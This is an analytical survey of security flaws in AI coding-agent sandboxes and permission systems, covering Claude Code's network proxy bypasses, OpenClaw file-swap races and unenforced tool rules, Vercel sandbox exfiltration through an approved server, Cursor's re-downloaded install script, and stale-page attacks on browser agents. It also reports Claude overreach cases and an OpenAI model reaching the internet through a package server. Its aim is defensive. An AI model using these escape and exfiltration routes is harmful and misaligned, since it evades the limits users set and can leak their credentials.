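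Undoing an agent's actions cannot take back what it has read, such as a password, so YoloFS attaches access rules to paths. A path may be open, closed, read-only or subject to the user's approval, and a folder's rule covers everything inside it unless a more specific rule applies. If a build script tries to read a private key, YoloFS pauses that access and shows the user the path. The rules apply regardless of which program attempts the access or how the agent spelled the command.

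The researchers tested this on 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as part of the job (one script deployed a project and then deleted the source code), but the changes stayed off the real disk until the user decided whether to keep them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS reduced the average number of approvals per task from 0.9 to 0.4, with almost no effect on the success rate.

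The final review is the weak spot. These tests used a program in place of the user, so they don't show whether a tired person would notice a deleted folder in a long list of changes. YoloFS also works only on Linux and only on files, so it cannot stage an email or a change to a database on another computer.

### What the other controls cost

An allowlist reverses the default, so a program its author never thought of needs approval. Approval requests interrupt users, who respond by widening the list. According to Anthropic's figures for June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43% allowed a whole interpreter, which has much the same effect. Narrow rules are hard to write because agents often wrap a simple edit in a long command that will never recur in the same form.

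An allowlist still matches text. Cursor's allowlist once approved a permitted command without detecting a second one nested inside it, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-54131* (2025). Cursor fixed this in version 1.3, but its documentation has described the allowlist as a "best effort system" and not a security control, and warned that bypasses may be possible.

Review by a second model takes extra computation and reduces reliability somewhat. Anthropic instructs its classifier to judge an action by its real effect, not its surface text, so putting a dangerous command in a harmless-looking wrapper should not get it through. The paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, while the classifier blocked 89% of them. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach by Claude and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. Those 52 cases were probably harder, because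 the question was often whether the user had given permission. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. All these figures come from Anthropic and concern its own product. The classifier also has to predict an action's effect before it happens. In the original design, it did not see the contents of files the agent had read, so it presumably had little information about a script that was already in the project.

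Limits enforced by the operating system don't depend on predicting what a command will do, but they can be inconvenient. In 41 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues reviewed, the sandbox did not suit the work. It blocked tests, builds or access to hardware, or it left valuable files inside the permitted area unprotected. Repeated offers to rerun blocked commands outside the sandbox also encourage users to switch it off. The strength of these limits could be measured better. Rashidi found no paper on isolation that tested its own defense with the kind of systematic search that broke the denylists.

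*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) applied the same principle to network requests in a small experiment. Dhuri placed a filter between three coding agents and a mock web service, and turned off the agents' own permission prompts. In 5 of 90 steps an agent tried to do something forbidden, and the filter blocked all 11 requests. In a separate set of 45 runs without the filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7. The filter checked the request itself, so it did not matter which command sent it. This was easier than filtering the open internet, though, because the filter covered only a few known routes on one service, whereas a filter for the open internet has to work out from a name or an address where each request will end up.

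## Network filters that read an address differently from the program behind them

A sandbox that limits network access usually has a filter that checks host names, such as `www.example.com`, against an allowlist. Computers connect by numeric address, so another component has to resolve the name, or look up its address, before connecting. If the filter and that component read the name differently, the agent can reach a computer the user didn't approve.

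Filtering by numeric address would avoid this, but many unrelated websites can share one address, so approving one site would also approve its neighbors.

### How the proxy decides

According to Anthropic, Claude Code sends network traffic from sandboxed commands through a proxy, which runs outside the sandbox and makes connections for them. The proxy compares the host name a command gives it with the allowlist. If the name matches, the proxy has the operating system resolve it and then connects. If a command needs a new domain, Claude Code asks the user. According to newer Anthropic documentation, in automatic mode Claude instead lists the hosts a command needs, and the classifier reviews them together with the command.

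According to the security vendor Penligent's analysis, *Claude Code Sandbox Bypass, When Agent Egress Becomes the Exfil Path*, the proxy does not decrypt the traffic. It therefore has to decide whether to allow a connection based on the name the command requested.

An allowlist entry can be a single name or a pattern such as `*.example.com`, which covers all names under `example.com`. The proxy tests a name against a pattern by comparing their endings, whereas the Filesystem server compared beginnings. Comparing endings is correct here because whoever controls `example.com` also controls every name that ends in `.example.com`. The dot before "example" excludes `badexample.com`, just as a slash would have kept Ana's agent out of `recipes-private`. The comparison is sound as long as the text the proxy checks ends where the name does.

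### An empty list that allowed everything

Aonan Guan, who leads cloud and AI security at Wyze Labs, published accounts of two flaws in this network sandbox. The first, CVE-2025-66479, involved an empty allowlist rather than a misread name. Anthropic's documentation said that an empty allowlist meant no network access, but the sandbox let every connection through.

The fault was in sandbox-runtime, the library that provides Claude Code's sandbox. A single test, whether the list of allowed domains contained any entries, determined both whether to restrict the network and whether to run the proxy that filters by name. An empty list gives the proxy nothing to approve, so the code didn't run it, but the code also dropped the network restriction. The fix separates the two decisions, and the restriction now applies whenever the user has configured the network, even if the list is empty.

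Here a missing list meant "no limits" and an empty list meant "nothing allowed", so treating an empty list as missing turned the strictest setting into the loosest. Any program that made an ordinary request would get through. A user could easily detect the bug by trying to open any website from inside the sandbox.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) lists the flaw's official severity score as only 1.8 out of ten. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), the score assumes that the attacker is already on the machine with high privileges and that only a little confidential data is lost. Those assumptions seem wrong for a coding agent. Prompt injection doesn't require an account on the machine, and people who block all network access probably have data there that they want to keep private.

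Guan reported the flaw to Anthropic but was not the first to do so. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) reproduces the advisory, the public notice of the flaw and its fix, which credits a GitHub user called bendrucker.

### A name that ended in two places

In the second flaw, the filter and the resolver read the same name differently because they followed the conventions of programming languages with different rules for where a string ends. A program in the sandbox could submit a malformed name that the filter allowed because it ended in an approved domain. The resolver stopped reading earlier and looked up only the first part, which named a different host, and the proxy then connected to that host.

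In the notation used for paths, *c(n)* was a host under the approved domain and *u(n)* was a host the attacker chose. Nothing changed between the check and the connection. Each component followed its own rules correctly, so testing either one alone might not have revealed the problem.

The flaw affected allowlists with wildcard patterns. An entry for one exact name would presumably have been safe, since the full malformed name would not have matched it. Ordinary software doesn't send malformed names, so an agent was unlikely to escape the sandbox this way by accident. A user who tested the sandbox with a few forbidden websites would have seen it block them all.

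An attacker therefore needed to run their own code inside the sandbox, and Guan pointed to prompt injection as the way to do that. He and other researchers had earlier hijacked several coding agents through GitHub comments and titles, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass*. The attacker's code could then steal credentials. Penligent notes that, by default, sandboxed commands can read common credential files and receive any passwords or keys stored in the environment of the program that started them.

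Guan advised people who ran Claude Code with a wildcard allowlist on a machine that held credentials to treat the whole period as "a potential exfiltration event" (Lyons, 2026, *Even Claude agrees*). That is a reasonable precaution for this group, but it isn't evidence that anyone stole anything. Users whose sandbox could not read any secrets faced much less risk.

### Parse once, then connect to what was parsed

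The usual fix for this kind of disagreement is to interpret the name only once. The proxy either refuses the requested text or converts it to one host name in standard form. It then compares that host name with the allowlist and connects to it without using the original text again, so the check and the connection start from the same value.

Resolvers generally accept names as text, so the resolver will parse *P(n)* again. *P* must therefore return only names that the resolver cannot interpret differently, which is why it has to reject malformed input. In principle, it could instead delete the offending characters, provided that the proxy then checked and used only the cleaned name. Rejecting the input is easier to implement correctly, however, and has almost no effect on legitimate programs, which have no reason to send such names.

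Anthropic's repair follows this pattern, according to Penligent's account of the code change. The library now rejects malformed names, including the kind Guan reported. It also converts numeric addresses written in different ways to one form, so that the address it checks matches the one the operating system will connect to.

Even when a proxy parses a domain name correctly, the name's owner can make it resolve to an address inside the user's company network. Penligent therefore suggests that a proxy may also need to check the resolved address. If it does, it should connect to that same address without looking the name up again, since the owner could change the answer in between. This is the network equivalent of Bishop and Dilger's advice to keep using an open file instead of returning to its path.

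Parsing names once would not have prevented the empty-list flaw, because the program misread the policy rather than a name. It would have helped to treat the policy similarly, by recording "no list", "an empty list" and "a list of domains" as three separate settings when the code first read the configuration. Later steps would then not have depended on the number of entries to determine what the user intended.

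### A fix without an advisory

Both flaws were in Claude Code's network sandbox from its general release, but users received very different amounts of information about them.

| | Empty allowlist | Host name that ended in two places |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox released | Version 2.0.24, October 20, 2025 | Version 2.0.24, October 20, 2025 |
| Fixed in Claude Code | 2.0.55, November 26, 2025 | 2.1.88, March 31, 2026 (Anthropic); 2.1.90 (Guan) |
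| Public record | CVE for sandbox-runtime, fixed in 0.0.16 | No CVE or advisory when Guan published on May 20, 2026 |

Guan complained that Anthropic had fixed the second flaw without issuing a CVE or an advisory or mentioning it in the release notes. Anthropic replied that its own security team had already found the flaw. It told SecurityWeek that it had put the fix in the library's public code on March 27 and shipped it in Claude Code four days later. A spokesperson said "anyone can view" the change. Guan's report arrived on April 3, so Anthropic closed it as a duplicate.

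Guan doesn't dispute that timeline. He told Lyons that vendors can reasonably differ on whether to issue CVEs, "but the advisory is a must". When Guan showed Claude the flaw, the model called it a real bypass, which Anthropic hadn't denied. The disagreement is mainly about whether a public code change is enough notice when a security limit that users configured themselves hasn't been working.

According to Penligent, the description of the code change explicitly named the bypass, but the release notes for version 2.1.90 listed ordinary features and fixes and did not clearly identify a security repair. Most users read the release notes at most. People who search code changes for weaknesses could learn about the flaw during the four days before the repaired version was available.

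This matters most to organizations that test each version before installing it, because they may put off an update that seems to contain only features. Installing the new version stops further leaks, but an advisory would also have prompted users to replace keys that might already have leaked and to search the network logs. Those logs may not help much, since Penligent warns that this traffic would not necessarily look like ordinary web requests.

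The CVE for the first flaw only partly solved this problem. Lyons reported that Anthropic declined to issue a separate one for Claude Code, saying "the root cause is in the library". The bug is in the library, but someone searching for vulnerabilities in Claude Code could easily miss a record filed under sandbox-runtime, a name that Guan says most users don't know. The record also appeared on December 4, eight days after the fixed version of Claude Code.

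For anyone still on an old version, 2.1.90 is the safer minimum because Guan and Anthropic agree that it contains the fix. A clean CVE scan is weak evidence that an agent's sandbox works, and so are release notes that don't mention security.

### Vercel Sandbox and the approved server

The cloud company Vercel offers a sandbox for running untrusted code, including code from agents. Its filter reads the host name that a program sends unencrypted at the start of an encrypted connection, so software in the sandbox doesn't need to know about a proxy. According to Vercel's *Sandbox firewall*, an empty policy blocks all traffic, while the default policy allows unrestricted internet access. Anthropic's library had missed this distinction.

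A program names a host when it opens a connection and again in the web request inside the encrypted connection. By default, the filter cannot see the second name. If the two names differ and the receiving server accepts the mismatch, the request may reach another site on the same infrastructure. Vercel acknowledges this in its documentation and adds that many providers reject mismatched requests. It advises users to approve hosts that serve a single purpose. Users can also add a rule that makes the firewall decrypt the request and replace the inner name with the approved one, so that the name checked is the name used. The rule must apply to every request for that host, because any request it skips will pass through unchanged.

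In October 2026 the startup AIR reported a different problem that correcting the inner name would not obviously solve. Its researchers prepared a special certificate, a file that servers use to verify identity. When code in the sandbox sent the certificate to an approved server, that server's handling of it triggered a request to a second server, which the researchers controlled. The request could carry data out. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sandbox never contacted the second server, so "everything looked fine" from its side, according to AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman.

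The filter identified the first destination correctly, so this is closer to Hardy's confused deputy than to the Claude Code flaw. The approved server used its own access to the internet on behalf of code that had none. Parsing the name once doesn't help, because the sandbox has no control over what an approved server does next. (A package server on an allowlist likewise became an OpenAI model's route to the internet, in an incident that GitLab (2026) describes.)

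Hoffman called the leak "very hard" to patch and said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time because the fix was not yet clear. Vercel did not immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. Hoffman also said that AIR had found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw but could not rule it out.

AIR has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a firewall for AI agents. It had announced $50 million in funding the month before (Townsend, 2026, *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million*). Hoffman presented the finding as a way out for an agent "going rogue", but the researchers designed the certificate themselves. The flaw seems to have gone unnoticed despite a good deal of scrutiny. Vercel had offered a total of $1 million for working attacks on the sandbox, in a contest due to close on September 1, and Hoffman believed the flaw was longstanding,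 so it was probably present during the contest.

Until a patch exists, users can approve fewer servers and keep secrets out of the sandbox. Vercel's firewall can add a password or key to a request after it leaves the sandbox, so code inside never holds the credential and can't leak it. This doesn't protect source code or customer records that the agent needs to read.

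## A file swapped between check and use: OpenClaw

*Escaping the Agent*, published in February 2026 by the research group at the security company Snyk, describes two flaws. In the first, unlike in most of the flaws so far, the check was right when it ran, but its result then went out of date. In the second, the software had a correct rule but never used it.

Both were in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people use as a personal assistant. Its owner messages it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram, and it can answer mail, manage a calendar, edit files and run commands. It first appeared in November 2025. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) reports that it gained more than 200,000 GitHub stars within weeks of its relaunch under its present name in January 2026.

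### Trusted and sandboxed sessions

A central process called the Gateway receives messages and passes on the model's tool calls. It runs on the host, outside any sandbox. OpenClaw treats the owner's conversation, the "main" session, as trusted. Group chats and channels count as "non-main", and the owner can sandbox only these sessions or all of them. Snyk says that sessions from remote integrations and plugins should also run with reduced access.

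The usual sandbox is a Docker container, an isolated environment that has its own file tree and shares only chosen folders with the host. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, a setting controls whether the container has read-write, read-only or no access to the agent's real workspace. With the default, "none", the container still has a separate workspace, which is stored on the host.

Sandboxing is off by default. Without it, the agent's tools already ran on the host, so there was no sandbox to escape. The flaws therefore mattered most to more careful owners, who had used the sandbox to contain a plugin they didn't fully trust or an agent that read mail from strangers.

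### A correct check with a short life

At the time, the container confined a sandboxed agent's commands, but the Gateway's own code carried out the agent's file operations on the host. That code had to keep each operation inside the workspace. It first called a helper that checked each part of the path in turn and refused the request if any was a symbolic link. If the helper found no links, a separate operation then opened the file by name and followed any link it met.

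This is the same race as in the example of Ana's soup recipe, except that a program in the container made the swap and the Gateway then opened whatever the link pointed to on the host. Bishop and Dilger's environmental condition held because the sandboxed program could write to the workspace, though nowhere else. The container's limits didn't help because the Gateway ran outside it.

A sandboxed agent could read or overwrite files on the host this way even when the owner had set workspace access to "none" or read-only. The flaw affected the tools for reading, writing and editing files, the handling of patches and images, and the code that chose the folder a command would run in.

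### What a success rate of 25% is worth

Snyk's method worked about 25% of the time. The researchers do not give the number of trials or describe the machine, so the figure is only a rough guide. An attacker who fails can try again, so the low success rate offers little protection.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

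1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

With *p* = 0.25, the chance of at least one success is 76% after five attempts and 94% after ten. An attacker needs four attempts on average. One success may be enough, because the owner can't make a stolen key secret again and the attacker loses little by failing. When an attempt fails, the tool returns a harmless file or refuses the request.

The same formula gives the value of making the race harder to win:

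| Success rate per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 17 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |

For small *p*, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as 1/*p*, so a race that is ten times harder to win takes about ten times as many attempts. Whether 4,603 attempts is a serious obstacle depends on what starts each one. A program that can trigger the file operation directly might need only minutes. If the model has to make a new tool call each time, the attack could take hours and leave a very odd log. A limit on attempts would have to be strict, since an attacker with a 25% chance per attempt has a 58% chance of succeeding within three.

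Real attempts aren't fully independent, because they share a machine and its timing. On some machines many attempts may fail together, and the formula would then overstate the danger, but a defender would be unwise to count on that.

Severity scores are inconsistent in how they account for the luck needed to win a race. OSV's *GHSA-9p3r-hh9g-5cmg* (2026), which records a later OpenClaw race, has two scores. The older version of the scale gives 8.2 and rates the attack as complex, while the newer version gives 9.4 and rates its complexity as low. The low rating fits better when the attacker can easily retry, because the chance of winning at least once grows with each attempt.

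### Opening each folder once

Snyk rejected adding a second check just before opening the file, because the swap can still happen after that check, as it did in Claude Code. More checks only lower *p*, which puts the attack one row further down the table.

Snyk's preferred remedy is the one that Jha recommends, a file descriptor (or handle) for each folder on the path. A function called `openat` lets a program open an item inside a folder by referring to the folder's handle. To reach the file *f* through the folders *d₁* to *dₙ*, the program proceeds as follows:

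1. It opens the workspace itself and keeps the handle *h₀*.
2. It asks for *d₁* inside *h₀*, with an instruction to fail if *d₁* is a link, and gets the handle *h₁*.
3. It repeats this for each folder, always starting from the last handle, until it has *hₙ*.
4. It opens *f* inside *hₙ* under the same instruction, and reads or writes through the handle it receives.

The operating system looks up a name and tests it for a link in a single operation, so there is no gap between the two. If an attacker replaces *d₂* with a link before the program reaches it, the request fails. If the attacker replaces it afterwards, the link has no effect because *h₂* still refers to the original folder. The same holds for every folder on the path, which addresses the weakness Bishop and Dilger found, that one replaceable folder is enough for an attack.

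The program has to open the path one name at a time, because if it gave `openat` the rest of the path at once, the operating system would by default follow any symbolic link along the way. It also has to refuse "..", which isn't a link. A hard link, which is a second ordinary name for the same file, needs a separate rule because the test for symbolic links doesn't detect it.

The `openat` function has been part of POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, since the 2008 edition. About twelve years ago, technorama asked the developers of the programming language Ruby to add it, in *New method File.openat()*.

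### Moving the work into the container

OpenClaw runs on Node.js, a JavaScript environment that doesn't offer `openat`. A Node.js program can hold a folder open, but it has to give a path again to open anything inside, which reintroduces the race.

Snyk therefore moved the file operations from the host into the Docker container. A program in the container can still swap a file for a link at the right moment, but the operating system now follows that link within the container's file tree, to a file the program could probably have opened anyway. In the notation used for the other flaws, *c(n)* and *u(n)* can still differ, but *u(n)* can no longer be an arbitrary file on the host.

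Snyk calls the method with handles the only completely secure way to perform file operations. That seems a little strong, because Snyk's own repair protects the host without closing the gap between check and use. The container still has to be set up properly, because a link can also lead to any sensitive host folder the owner shares with it.

Some gaps mattered even inside the container, because a container can hold both writable and read-only folders. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-32977*, OpenClaw checked the destination of a write but used an ordinary path for the final move, so a race could put the file outside the approved writable area. GitLab's *GHSA-mj4p-rc52-m843* (2026) describes the same mistake one step earlier, when OpenClaw created the temporary file it would later move into place. Version 2026.3.11, released in March, fixed both.

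### The entry point that left out the sandbox's rules

The second flaw concerned which tools a session could use. OpenClaw has several layers of tool rules: a general profile, rules for all agents, rules for one agent, rules for a group chat and rules for the helper agents that an agent can start. The sandbox has another set, which can forbid such tools as the browser or the controls of the Gateway. A tool should be available to a sandboxed session only if every layer allows it:

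*T* = *T*(profile) ∩ *T*(global) ∩ *T*(agent) ∩ *T*(group) ∩ *T*(helper) ∩ *T*(sandbox)

where ∩ means "in both sets".

Programs could also call tools through a web address on the Gateway, `/tools/invoke`. The code behind it applied the first five sets of rules but not the sixth, so a tool that only the sandbox's rules forbade remained available. The caller needed valid Gateway credentials, which a remote integration or plugin might have even though its owner intended to confine it.

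The owner's rule was correct, and OpenClaw had code to look it up but didn't call it here. Snyk submitted changes that identify the session's sandbox and add its rules to the others.

Unlike the race, this omission involved no timing or swapped file, so a forbidden call would succeed every time. A single test that tried a forbidden tool through this entry point could have revealed it. Ordinary tests would have missed the race, because the path check works correctly unless the file is swapped. An agent with the right credentials might also have used a forbidden tool by accident, whereas it is hard to see how an agent would exploit the race without trying to.

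Snyk had to change where the file operations took place to close the race, but only had to add a missing lookup to correct the omission. However, developers have to remember that lookup at every other entry point, including any added later.

### The same mistakes elsewhere in OpenClaw

Snyk's post doesn't name the first release that contained the fixes. OpenClaw's May 2026 documentation lists the read, write, edit and patch tools among those that run inside the sandbox when it is enabled, which matches the fix for the race condition. But the same kind of race condition kept appearing in other parts of the program.

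On March 2, advisories described two more bugs of this kind. GitLab's *GHSA-7xmq-g46g-f8pv* (2026) describes how OpenClaw checked the path of an image or other media file and later read the file separately. GitLab's *GHSA-x82f-27x3-q89c* (2026) describes a function for writing within a permitted folder that could create a file outside that folder or erase the contents of one. Checking a file after opening it is less effective for writes than for reads, because opening a file for writing can itself create or empty it.

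A race condition in reads from remote sandboxes, which received two severity scores, was reported in April. OSV's *GHSA-rm5c-4rmf-vvhw* (2026) records another in the part of the patching tool that deletes files and creates folders. OpenClaw already had defenses based on file descriptors, but these operations bypassed them. Version 2026.3.31 fixed both races.

Researchers at the data security company Cyera then found two races in the code for OpenShell, an optional alternative to Docker. Cyera's *Four New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes one in reading files and one in writing them. OpenClaw's developers merged fixes that used file descriptors the day after the report. Version 2026.4.22 contains the fix for the write race, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-44112* (2026), and OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, is later than every version mentioned here. Cyera warns that internet scans found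 between 65,000 and 180,000 publicly reachable copies of OpenClaw. Far fewer were probably vulnerable to these races, because an attack required the owner to have chosen OpenShell and the attacker to have code running inside it.

OpenClaw also had several bugs in which rules were missing or not applied. At the same `/tools/invoke` address, it did not by default forbid tools that start or control other agent sessions, according to GitLab's *GHSA-943q-mwmv-hhvh* (2026). Version 2026.2.14 fixed this, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25115*. GitLab's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026) reports that OpenClaw filtered its list of tools and then added more from bundled MCP servers, so the new ones escaped the filter. Version 2026.4.20 fixed this by applying all the rules, including the sandbox's, in a final pass, according to OSV's *GHSA-qrp5-gfw2-gxv4* (2026), which is a sturdier design than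 relying on each source of tools to filter its own. Corgea's *OpenClaw* entry for CVE-2026-53818 describes another way for a caller to skip rules reserved for the owner.

Suwansathit and colleagues found the same pattern in 470 OpenClaw advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026, 39 of which concerned the container boundary. They trace much of the whole set to OpenClaw making trust decisions separately at each place in the code, so a fix in one place doesn't protect the others. The total is partly due to the attention OpenClaw has received from security researchers, which few other agents have matched.

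In their security roadmap, OpenClaw's developers similarly treat an advisory as evidence of a class of bugs, and they describe 148 automated rules that search code changes for repeats of old mistakes. They have also gathered their file operations into a shared library, *fs-safe*, so that developers don't have to write separate checks for each feature.

According to OpenClaw's *Secure file operations* documentation as of November 2026, the library now includes a small compiled component that provides what Node.js lacks. The component uses `openat2`, a newer relative of `openat`, on Linux and comparable functions on macOS and Windows. Snyk's statement that the race "can't even be properly fixed in Node.js" therefore applies only to programs without such a component.

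If the component is missing, many operations by default fall back to ordinary Node.js functions with extra checks, which can leave a gap between check and use. Owners can choose a strict setting that refuses those operations instead, but some functions then stop working on Windows and on older Linux systems. OpenClaw claims only that the component "narrows filesystem race windows", and it recommends separate user accounts, separate machines or a sandbox to protect against a hostile user on the same computer.

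## Inspections and approvals that go out of date

In OpenClaw's races, ordinary code checked the file and then opened it, so an attacker had only a moment between the two steps to swap it. When a model does the checking, the gap lasts as long as the model takes to respond. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) measured this gap for an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. Over ten tasks, the time between the screenshot and the resulting click averaged 6.5 seconds and reached 13 seconds at its longest. When a person approves something once and the software remembers the answer, the gap can last for months. Rashidi's survey lists authorization that is "checked once and trusted forever" as one of four root causes that recur across the field.

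### Tasks that rely on an earlier reading

Suppose Ana asks an agent to find a free evening in her calendar and book a dinner. The agent reads the calendar, takes a few seconds to choose an evening, and adds the dinner. If someone else fills that evening in the meantime, the agent double-books her, although it read the calendar correctly.

*Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduces TOCTOU-Bench, a benchmark for this problem. Lilienthal and Hong started from the 97 tasks of AgentDojo, a test suite with simulated banking, travel, Slack and office software, and removed those that were about prompt injection or needed only one tool call. For each of the remaining 66, they read through the correct sequence of tool calls that AgentDojo supplies. They labeled a task vulnerable if a later call assumes that something read by an earlier call hasn't changed, when it could have. By this test,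 56 of the 66 tasks were vulnerable. When an agent running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, planned the same tasks, 55 of its plans were vulnerable.

No attacker took part in the study. A plan labeled vulnerable has a gap between a check and the action that relies on it (Bishop and Dilger's programming condition), but somebody untrusted may not be able to change the calendar or the inbox during that gap, or may not gain from doing so. The figure of 56 out of 66 mostly reflects how often useful work involves looking at something before acting on it.

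Lilienthal and Hong tried three countermeasures:

- **Prompt rewriting.** A model rewrites the user's request to encourage single-step actions, or a fresh check just before acting. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53, and no safe task became vulnerable.
- **State monitoring.** GPT-4o reads the descriptions of the tools and marks each pair in which the second tool might rely on what the first one read. A monitor then follows the agent's calls and stops any call that would complete a marked pair. It caught 25% of the vulnerable tasks when it followed AgentDojo's own sequences, but only 14% when it followed the agent's plans.
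- **Fused tools.** A single tool replaces a marked pair, so the model no longer thinks between the two steps. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.7 seconds to 0.07.

The monitor's weakness was missed cases, not false alarms. Lilienthal and Hong also report a score called the area under the curve, which for a detector that answers only yes or no equals

½ (share of vulnerable tasks caught + 1 − share of safe tasks flagged).

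Their scores of 0.62 and 0.57 both imply that the monitor flagged almost no safe tasks, although there were only about ten safe tasks to flag. They think it missed so much because it had only the tools' descriptions, while the human labelers also considered the user's request and the agent's plan.

With all three countermeasures in place, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. Over 66 tasks, that is a fall from about eight runs to about five, which could easily be chance. The 12% is also oddly low, given that 55 of the plans counted as vulnerable. It may cover only runs that the monitor flagged, since 14% of 55 is about eight. If so, the true share was much higher both before and after the countermeasures.

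Better instructions were unlikely to help much, because most of AgentDojo's correct sequences are vulnerable too. Fusing tools helps more, but it leaves a short gap and works only when the model doesn't need to evaluate the first result. A fused tool could book Ana's first free evening, but it couldn't choose the one that would suit her. A more promising fix is in the calendar itself, which could reject a booking if the evening is no longer free.

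### Pages that change before the click

Web pages change on their own, so browser agents face this problem even without an attacker. In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Forbes homepage, where an advertisement can load late and cover part of the area the agent has decided to click. A person would notice and wait, but the agent is still reasoning about the earlier page, so its click lands on the advertisement.

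They tested ten open-source agents on nine pages that they had built and on five real websites. The changes were of three kinds:

| What changes during the gap | Example | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| The layout | A subscription box appears over a link | 7 of 10 |
| The data | A ticket's price rises above the user's limit | 10 of 10 |
| The time left | A one-time login code expires | 10 of 10 |

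The seven agents that failed on layout click at screen coordinates. The other three select a page element, such as a particular link, so their click follows the link if it moves and normally fails if it disappears. Selecting an element has an advantage similar to that of using a file descriptor instead of a path, and it has a similar limit. It doesn't help when the "Buy" button stays in place but the price beside it changes.

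On the real websites, 44 of the 50 combinations of agent and site went wrong. Jiang and colleagues picked sites that were known to change, with rotating promotions on eBay and Amazon, live prices on Yahoo Finance and CoinMarketCap, and a shared Google spreadsheet, so the result does not estimate how common the problem is on the web. Two of the tasks asked for the current price of a share or of Bitcoin, and anyone who takes ten seconds to answer may give a stale figure. The researchers counted mismatches but did not score their potential harm, which varies a great deal. An expired code usually causes a failed login, whereas a purchase above the user's limit costs money.

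### Checking the page again

Jiang and colleagues added a defense to one of the agents, a sample application from OpenAI. While the model generates its next action, a monitor in the browser records changes to the page's structure, text and element sizes. Just before the agent acts, the software checks this record. If it finds a relevant change, it cancels the action and alerts the user.

The agent failed in all 14 cases without the monitor, and in none of them with it over ten runs each. A warning in the prompt to watch for page updates made no measurable difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds to each step, while the model's reasoning typically takes 5 to 15 seconds.

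A gap of about 0.13 seconds remained between the check and the click. Suppose the model's thinking time is equally likely to fall anywhere between *a* and *b* seconds, and the remaining gap lasts *w* seconds. An attacker who schedules a single change to the page can then hit the gap with a probability of at most

*w* / (*b* − *a*),

provided that *w* is smaller than *b* − *a*. For thinking times of 10 to 15 seconds, the limit is 2.6%. In practice, two ways of timing the change succeeded 2 and 3 times in 1,000 trials each, about a hundredth of the rate at which Snyk won its race against OpenClaw. An attacker who moves too early also gives the game away, because the software cancels the action and alerts the user.

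The main drawback is probably needless alerts. Jiang and colleagues counted triggered vulnerabilities, so a cancelled action counts as a success for the defense even if the agent never finishes its task. They acknowledge that refreshed advertisements and other harmless updates can cause unnecessary pauses. An agent that takes ten seconds to choose an action might rarely be able to click on a page whose prices change every few seconds.

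A recheck can also fail because it compares the wrong thing. Xu tested one that compared screenshots, and it missed nearly all invisible changes to a web page.

### An install script downloaded twice

Some agents inspect software before they install it. In *Bypassing Cursor Agents Guardrails through a Script Inspection Design Flaw* (2026), Tal Lavi of the security company Arnica reports that this inspection could be worthless in Cursor. Cursor's agent downloaded an install script, read it and judged it safe. It then followed the tool's installation instructions, downloading the script again and running the new copy.

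The agent's inspection was reliable only if both downloads contained the same script. A server can return different content for each request, and in Lavi's test the script that ran was not the one the agent had read. The script that ran could read the passwords and keys stored in the developer's environment. The agent normally hides such secrets in its answers, but that didn't prevent a script from reading them directly.

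Lavi's test used Claude Sonnet 4.6, which inspected the script. Some weaker models, including Cursor's own Composer 1.5, installed the tool without inspecting the script, so an attacker targeting them would not have needed a second version. The agent also refused some of Lavi's earlier, less convincing attempts. The fix is to run the copy the agent has already read, or to confirm the new copy has the same cryptographic hash.

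Cursor classified the report as out of scope because a user has to tell the agent to install software from an untrusted host. There is a good case for that decision. Installing software means running code that its supplier chose. A hostile supplier who couldn't switch the script could put the same malicious code in the program itself or in a later update, where a quick inspection would probably miss it. The inspection was also the model's choice, not a limit that Cursor enforced. If every poor judgment by a model counted as a vulnerability, the number of reports could make it harder to notice flaws in the limits that users depend on. The organizers of Pwn2Own made a similar distinction.

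That seems a good reason not to call it a vulnerability, but a weaker reason to leave the behavior alone. Lavi points out that the instruction to install might come from a compromised repository or a prompt injection, in which case the user never chose the host. And a user who watches the agent read a script and call it safe will assume that the agent then runs the same script. The fix is simple because the agent already has the file.

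### Actions before the trust decision

Two flaws in Claude Code let an action run before the check was complete. When a user starts Claude Code in an unfamiliar folder, they see a dialog where they can say whether they trust the folder. This matters because a project can contain its own Claude Code settings. Teams use these settings to share tools, but anyone who can change the project's files can edit them.

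The first flaw let code in a project run before the user had accepted the dialog, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59536* (2025). Researchers at the security company Check Point traced it to settings that approve MCP servers in advance. As Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) explain in *Caught in the Hook*, a project could define a server and also approve it in the user's place. Starting a server runs a command, and Claude Code did this before the user had answered the dialog. Since version 1.0.111, Claude Code has waited for the user to approve such a server before starting it, regardless of the project's settings.

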